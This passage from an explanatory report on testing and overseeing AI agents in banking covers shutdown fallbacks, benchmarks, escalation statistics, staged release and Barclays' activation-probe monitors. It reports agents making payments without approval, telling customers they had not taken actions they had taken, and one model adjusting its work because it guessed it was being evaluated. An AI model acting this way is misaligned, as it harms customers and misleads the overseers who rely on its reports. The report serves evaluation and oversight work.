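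A shutdown also leaves cases half-finished. If the agent has blocked a customer's card but not ordered a new one, stopping the agent leaves her without a card. The bank should list these cases as soon as it shuts the agent down, with the most urgent first.

### Enough staff to take the work back

During an outage, people have to do the agent's work. The bank in the earlier example has 10,000 cases a day and 17 reviewers. If an employee takes 20 minutes to handle each case from the beginning, the bank would need about 513 people to handle them all. It can't keep nearly 500 extra people on standby for an outage.

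The bank can prepare for the urgent cases, such as blocked cards and frauds still under way. If there are 500 of these a day, it needs 26 people, so it must find nine more even if all 17 reviewers leave their usual work. The other 9,500 cases a day wait, and after three days the backlog is 28,500. If a speed cap limits the agent to 12,000 cases a day when it returns, clearing the backlog takes about two weeks, because 10,000 new cases still arrive each day.

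The nine extra employees could come from other departments, but before the outage they need training, logins and authority to make payments. They also need regular practice, because someone who has spent two years approving an agent's proposals may have forgotten how to investigate a disputed payment herself. The bank could have each of them handle a few ordinary cases every week without the agent's help.

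US banks are testing backup procedures for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews, one of Reuters' sources said. The tests need to include a busy day. After Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced job cuts, calls rose and managers had to arrange overtime, even though the bank's voice bot was still running.

Managers should decide in advance which work can wait and what they will tell customers. A bank might postpone routine refunds for two days but keep its fraud line fully staffed. If it can't find 26 trained people even for the urgent cases, it should reduce the agent's share of the work now, while it still has time to train more people.

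## How are these systems tested before and after they go live?

A bank needs to test three things before it lets an AI agent refund disputed payments. The first is whether the agent completes the task correctly, such as by refunding £180 to the customer who is owed it. The second is whether it escalates cases when it should, for example when a customer mentions a call from "the security team" that may have been a scam. The third is whether the agent and the bank's staff together give customers good outcomes, because the agent may escalate the right cases to a team that has no time for them.

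Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, are best at measuring whether an AI agent completes its task. A few now also measure escalation, but none can show how a particular bank's staff will perform.

### Can the agent finish the task?

The best-known tests of customer service agents are the τ-bench ("tau-bench") family. In each task, a language model plays a customer, and the agent must talk to the customer, follow the firm's policy and use tools to change records. The original version covers retail and airline service. A second version, τ²-bench, adds telecom support, where the customer can also take actions. Chen and colleagues used the retail and airline tasks in τ²-bench to test their router for difficult requests. The test scores an attempt mainly by comparing the final database with the correct one.

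*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) added 97 banking tasks. The agent has to find the bank's rules among 698 documents, which also describe 51 tools that it can't use until it has read about them. An average task requires about 19 documents and nine or ten tool calls. In one task, a customer who has lost her wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the rules for that card and its transaction history require the agent to cancel it.

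The agent can also call a tool that transfers the customer to a person. If it transfers a request it should have completed, the database will be wrong and the agent fails. But when the correct outcome is to change nothing, a needless transfer and a correct refusal may leave the database in the same state, so the score is a weak measure of whether the agent escalates correctly.

In March 2026, the best model completed 25.5% of the banking tasks. When the agents received the necessary documents at the start, the best score was 39.7%, so finding the rules was only part of the difficulty. Some agents guessed what a vague request meant instead of asking. Others believed the customer too readily. In one task, the bank's system shows that a dispute is still under review, but the customer claims the bank has approved it, and many agents pay the credit without checking.

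Scores have since risen. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* puts Qwen3.8 Max first on the current banking test with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. The test has had more than one version, and *Learning on the Job* (2026), for example, used version 1.0.1. Some of the rise may therefore come from changes to the tasks or to how agents search the documents. On the telecom tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 99.3%, according to LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, so a supplier that quotes only the telecom score gives a bank little useful information.

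Insurance has fewer tests. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) describes a set of 516 support tasks, including 101 on car insurance and 104 on IT support at an online bank. The paper notes that an agent fails if it makes the right decision but records it in a non-standard way. This rule is strict, though a claims system might also reject such an entry.

### Why one success is not enough

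Thousands of customers may ask a bank's agent for the same thing, so it has to succeed repeatedly. The τ-bench tests measure this with pass^k, the probability that the agent completes a task in all of k independent attempts. If a tester runs a task n times and the agent succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from c. An agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts has a pass^1 of 75%, a pass^2 of 54% and a pass^8 of zero. The overall score is the average across tasks. On the banking tasks in March, the best pass^4 was 13.4%, about half the best score for a single attempt.

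*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) ran newer models eight times on each of 50 tasks at two simulated banks. Half the tasks consist of a single assignment. In the other half, a simulated employee supplies information, approves payments and changes instructions along the way. A full pass means the agent met every requirement.

| Model | Full passes, single assignments | Full passes, changing instructions | Tasks with changing instructions passed at least once (of 25) | Passed all eight times (of 25) |
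|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55% | 42.5% | 14 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42% | 44% | 18 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38.5% | 36.5% | 19 | 1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 34% | 36.5% | 22 | 0 |

On the tasks with changing instructions, the differences between the models' average scores could be due to chance, but the models seem to fail in quite different ways. Sol never completed 11 of the 25 tasks but completed five every time. Grok completed nearly every task at least once but none reliably. A bank could probably make better use of Sol, because it could assign people the kinds of work that Sol can't do. With Grok, it wouldn't know in advance which attempts would fail.

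Even eight successes out of eight are limited evidence, because an agent with a true success rate of only 69% would succeed all eight times in about one of every 20 such tests.

Princeton's *Benchmark*, a public leaderboard for the τ-bench airline tasks, also scores agents on consistency, predictability, robustness and safety. It uses a cleaned set of tasks because faults in a test can lower an agent's score.

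### What a correct balance can hide

Agents often reach the right decision without finishing the work. In Bank-World's single assignments, the four models made an acceptable main decision in 574 attempts but left required actions undone in 173 of them, or 30%. In 27 of 32 attempts at one task, they deducted $344.20 in fees when calculating a merchant's credit and then charged the fees again.

Agents also moved money without permission. Rupawalla checked approvals in nine of the tasks with changing instructions. In 41 of the 255 attempts that made a payment, the payment didn't match an approval. The agent had no approval in 31 cases, paid too much in five and paid $20.47 too little in five. All 41 came from Gemini, Sol and Opus, and none from Grok. A payment system that compares each request with a stored approval should reject all of these payments, but somebody would still have to finish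 the work.

In another task, a customer wants to keep some of the money from a truck sale for payroll but hasn't given the amount. In one attempt, Grok noted that the amount was missing but still put the whole $10,105.91 in his operating account. Under the test's rules, even guessing the correct $6,000 fails, because the agent had no instruction to pay it. Rupawalla concludes that firms should not yet use agents unsupervised for financial workflows.

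The conversation can be misleading too. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, gave four models 156 cases at a simulated bank whose rules paraphrase EU law. A program scored the attempts based on the actions the agents took. In 26% of the attempts that broke a rule, the agent took an action and then told the customer it had not, so a compliance officer who read only the chat would have recorded a correct refusal.

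The 26% figure comes from an exploratory analysis in which language models judged the messages and a person checked their work. Huyut, who works at a Turkish bank, also used fairly small models with their reasoning mode switched off, so the rate may be lower for stronger models. Whatever the exact figure, testers should read the log of actions as well as the conversation and the final balance. In CXBench, another benchmark Huyut cites, 80.1% of the attempts that reached the right outcome broke the rules in the process.

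### Does the agent escalate when it should?

A test of escalation needs cases where the agent should involve a person. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which does not cover finance, testers remove information that the agent needs and give it a tool for asking a person. With complete information, models succeeded at least once in three attempts on 75% to 89% of tasks. When they had to judge whether to ask, the range fell to 4% to 24%. So an agent can be good at a task but very poor at noticing when it lacks the information to do it.

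Two measures of escalation are recall, the share of cases needing a person that the agent passes on, and precision, the share of its escalations that were necessary. Atreya and colleagues report that NatWest's agent for fraud and dispute reports exceeded 90% on both. Suppose 500 of a bank's 10,000 daily cases need a person. With 90% recall and precision, the agent would escalate 450 of those 500, miss the other 50, and send staff 50 cases that it could have handled.

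A bank also has to check whether people or software did the scoring. NatWest's automated scores matched human ratings in 76% to 92% of cases on objective criteria, but in only about 60% on qualities such as empathy and frustration. It would be risky to use similar automated scores to judge whether an agent escalates frustrated customers in time.

In Huyut's bank, if a customer reports an unauthorised payment more than thirteen months old, the agent must block the card and escalate the case. In 3,120 attempts across all cases, the agents failed to escalate such a claim 60 times. Huyut counts missing escalations separately from forbidden actions, which is useful because an agent can avoid one type of error by making more of the other.

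*Act or Escalate?* found that models differ in when they escalate decisions to people, and it recommends measuring this before deployment. Overconfident models make decisions they should hand to a person, while underconfident ones escalate work they could do themselves. A bank that changes its model may need a different number of reviewers even if the new model is equally accurate.

### Release in stages

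Some benchmarks also include the person. *HAS-Bench* (2026), also outside finance, compares an agent working alone with arrangements in which a person works as its partner or takes the initiative. The people are simulated, so the benchmark can help compare designs but can't show whether a tired employee would notice a wrong payee. A bank has to test that with its own staff, for example by planting known errors in the work they review.

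In its draft, the Financial Stability Board asks firms to match testing and monitoring to the importance and risk of each use of AI. A bank could use four stages to release an agent that moves money.

| Stage | What the agent does | What the bank can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Handles past cases in a test system | How its decisions compare with known outcomes | How a customer would have answered a new question |
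| Alongside staff | Proposes actions on live cases, which employees decide without seeing the proposals | How it copes with current cases and how many it would escalate | How customers react to it |
| Small live share | Handles perhaps 1% of cases, first with approval and then alone | Repeat contacts, complaints and failed hand-overs | Rare errors and the effects of full volume |
| Wider use | Takes on more cases in steps | Whether staff can keep up | Errors that nobody looks for |

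In a replay, the bank must hide from the agent everything it learned after the original decision. If the file for a disputed payment includes the merchant's later admission of a mistake, the agent can copy the answer. The original decision may also have been wrong, so an expert should settle disagreements between the agent and the record.

The test system needs to be separate from the live one, or a test refund could send real money. US banks have kept test environments isolated since the break-in at Hugging Face, according to Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*.

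When the agent works alongside staff, the bank should check some of the cases where they agree. The agent and an employee may both have missed the same sign of fraud, and a high rate of agreement would hide this.

The bank should randomly choose the small share of live cases it gives the agent. If it chooses easy ones, good results will tell it little about how the agent would handle the rest. The test must also run long enough to detect small differences. Suppose 10% of customers normally make contact again about the same problem, and the agent raises this to 12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the bank needs about 3,800 cases handled by the agent and as many handled by staff. If the agent handles 1% of 10,000 daily cases, that takes 38 days.

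Before each stage, the bank should decide which results would make it stop. Otherwise, the team that built the agent can easily explain away a bad week.

### How many escalations did the agent miss?

Once the agent works alone, its escalation rate shows how many cases it passed to people but not how many it should have passed on. To estimate missed escalations, the bank has to review cases the agent completed by itself.

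Suppose the bank's agent escalates 5% of its 10,000 daily cases and completes the other 9,500. Over a month, the bank draws 1,000 completed cases at random. Experts check each one and find none that should have gone to a person. If the true rate of missed escalations is p, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)^1,000

Suppose a bank checks about 1,000 cases and finds no missed escalations. If the true miss rate were about 0.3%, the chance of finding none would be 5%, so 0.3% is the 95% upper bound. Dividing three by the number of cases checked gives roughly the same bound. At 9,500 cases a day, the agent could therefore still be missing up to about 28 escalations a day.

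The checks would take 200 hours and cost £8,000, at 12 minutes and £8 each. To lower the upper bound to one missed escalation a day, the experts would have to check about 28,500 cases and find no missed escalations, which would cost about £228,000.

If the experts find three missed escalations in the 1,000 cases, the best estimate is also 0.3%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06% to 0.87%, or roughly 6 to 83 a day. The experts will overlook some missed escalations. If they recognise only 80% of them, finding none in 1,000 cases gives an upper bound of 36 a day.

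A bank can find more errors by checking more of the cases where errors are likely. Suppose 500 of the 9,500 cases completed each day come close to triggering an escalation. Over the month, the bank checks 500 of these borderline cases and finds 10 that should have been escalated, then checks 500 of the others and finds none. It estimates that escalation was missed in 2% of borderline cases, or 10 a day. If it combined the two samples without adjusting for how many cases each group contains, it would estimate 1% of all completed cases, or 95 a day.

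Extra checks on borderline cases leave fewer checks for ordinary ones. If the bank checks only 500 ordinary cases, the upper bound on missed escalations among the other 9,000 a day rises to 0.6%, or about 54. The bank should therefore keep a reasonably large random sample. It should also sample messages and events that the system dismissed without opening a case, because a sample of completed cases will never include them.

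### Testing for rare, severe errors

Random samples often miss rare but serious failures. Suppose an agent handles 9,500 cases a day and helps a criminal empty a customer's savings once in every 100,000 cases. This would happen about every 11 days, but a random sample of 1,000 cases would have only a 1% chance of including one.

The bank can instead write test cases in which a criminal is coaching the customer by phone. It might create 300 versions of the conversation, varying the amount, the story and how openly the customer mentions the caller. If the agent escalates all 300, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. At that rate, if five real customers a day were in this position, the agent would fail about once every 20 days on average.

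That estimate holds only if the test cases resemble real ones. Fraud investigators should help write the test cases, and the bank should add a new one whenever a customer, an employee or another bank reports a failure. The bank can also search its logs for dangerous combinations of events, such as a large payment within a day of a password reset.

Rules with sharp limits need test cases on both sides of the limit. Huyut's bank gives customers 14 days to withdraw from a credit agreement, so the test includes agreements signed 5, 13, 14, 15 and 30 days earlier. The agents handled only about 67% to 71% of the withdrawal cases correctly, whichever set-up they used. A second check by the same model didn't help, probably because the model repeated its mistake with the dates. A bank could avoid many of these errors by having an ordinary program count the days.

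Test cases should look like ordinary work, because agents sometimes notice they are being tested. During Bank-World's development, Gemini split one credit into two because it reasoned that "the evaluator must see two DEPOSIT transactions". This was harmless, but an agent that guesses what a tester wants may behave differently with a customer.

### Updates and independent validation

An agent can change after it has passed every test, for example when its supplier updates the model. Naresh Raheja, a former official at the US bank supervisor, warns that deployed agents can behave in ways that testing did not reveal, according to The News International's *S banks go on the defensive for tighter controls against AI agents*.

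Before an update, the bank should run the old and new versions on the same cases and compare the results case by case. Suppose each version gets 950 of 1,000 cases right, but the new one corrects 30 of the old one's errors and makes 30 new ones. If 25 of the new errors concern hotel deposits, customers with these disputes will get much worse service even though overall accuracy is the same.

Changes to the software around the model, which Huyut calls the harness, can also affect test results. The harness controls what the model sees, which tools it can use and how its actions are checked. One model handled 93.6% of cases correctly when a second copy reviewed each action, but 82.1% when it had to search for the bank's policy, which moved it from first to last among the four models. The harness made no detectable difference for another model, and the evidence that harnesses affect models differently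 fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Still, a bank has good reason to repeat the tests even if it changes only its search tool.

Once the agent is live, the bank should track the escalation rate for each type of case. If the rate falls from 5% to 3% on 10,000 cases a day, the agent is completing another 200 cases a day without passing them to a person. The agent may have improved, or it may have stopped detecting problems. The bank can find out which by checking a sample of the kinds of case the agent used to escalate.

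People who didn't build the agent should validate it. American guidance on model risk leaves agents out, and Huyut points out that the British equivalent covers AI only as part of firms' general use of models. Validators therefore have to decide for themselves what to examine. Huyut's results suggest they should validate the model and the harness together. Validators also need test cases the developers have never seen, since developers can tune an agent to a familiar test.

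Validators should check the scoring too. In Bank-World, two language models agreed on more than 96% of the criteria they judged, but Rupawalla warns that their agreement doesn't prove them right. Both were also among the models being tested. Rupawalla keeps the tasks private so that developers can't train on them, but this also makes the results hard for outsiders to check.

### Barclays' research on a model's internal state

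All of these tests look at what an agent does or writes. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026), two researchers at Barclays, instead tried to predict an agent's next action from the numbers inside the model, called activations.

The researchers first used a sparse autoencoder, a program that re-expresses the model's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features respond to recognisable subjects, such as passwords or numerical data. They then trained two simple classifiers, called probes, on these features. One predicts whether the agent needs a tool at this step, and the other rates the risk of the next tool call as low, medium or high. Looking up a record is usually low risk, while logging in or sending a message to an outsider is high risk.

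The probes were tested on two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. The first probe was right in 75.3% and 71.4% of cases. The risk probe was right in 90.3% and 88.5%, but most tool calls in the test were low risk. For GPT-OSS, a program that always answered "low" would have been right 88.8% of the time. The probe identified 49 of the 69 high-risk calls and rated 17 of the rest as low risk. It also wrongly rated 20 other calls as high risk. It could help to choose actions for review, but a bank couldn't safely use it as the only check.

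The probe that detects missed tool calls may be more useful to a bank. In a replay of recorded tasks, GPT-OSS failed to use a tool in 34.2% of the steps that required one, and the probe flagged about three-quarters of these failures. A bank could use the warning to stop an agent from answering a customer before it has opened her payment history. On a second benchmark, GPT-OSS called a tool in 56.3% of the steps that needed none, compared with 7.7% in the replay. The researchers say the warning thresholds need recalibration for a new set of tools, so a bank would have to adjust them for its own.

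A probe trained directly on the activations was more accurate on the main test data, but Tatsat and Shater prefer the features because an investigator can see which ones caused a warning. Accepting lower accuracy is reasonable if someone has to explain why the bank stopped a payment, but a feature labelled "numerical data" may not explain much.

Other research supports the general idea. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* found that the activations of 12 models showed which tool they would choose next. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* found that probes could spot high-stakes conversations about as well as medium-sized language models, with roughly a millionth of the computation. That would make it practical to screen every step and send only the suspicious ones to a check that needs more computation.

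To use this method, a bank needs access to the model's activations, which suppliers of closed models don't normally give. The risk ratings also describe the type of action, so a refund to the wrong customer could get the same rating as a refund to the right one. *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (Mannix, 2026), which is probably about the same work, describes it as a research set-up. There is no public evidence that Barclays uses it on customers' cases.
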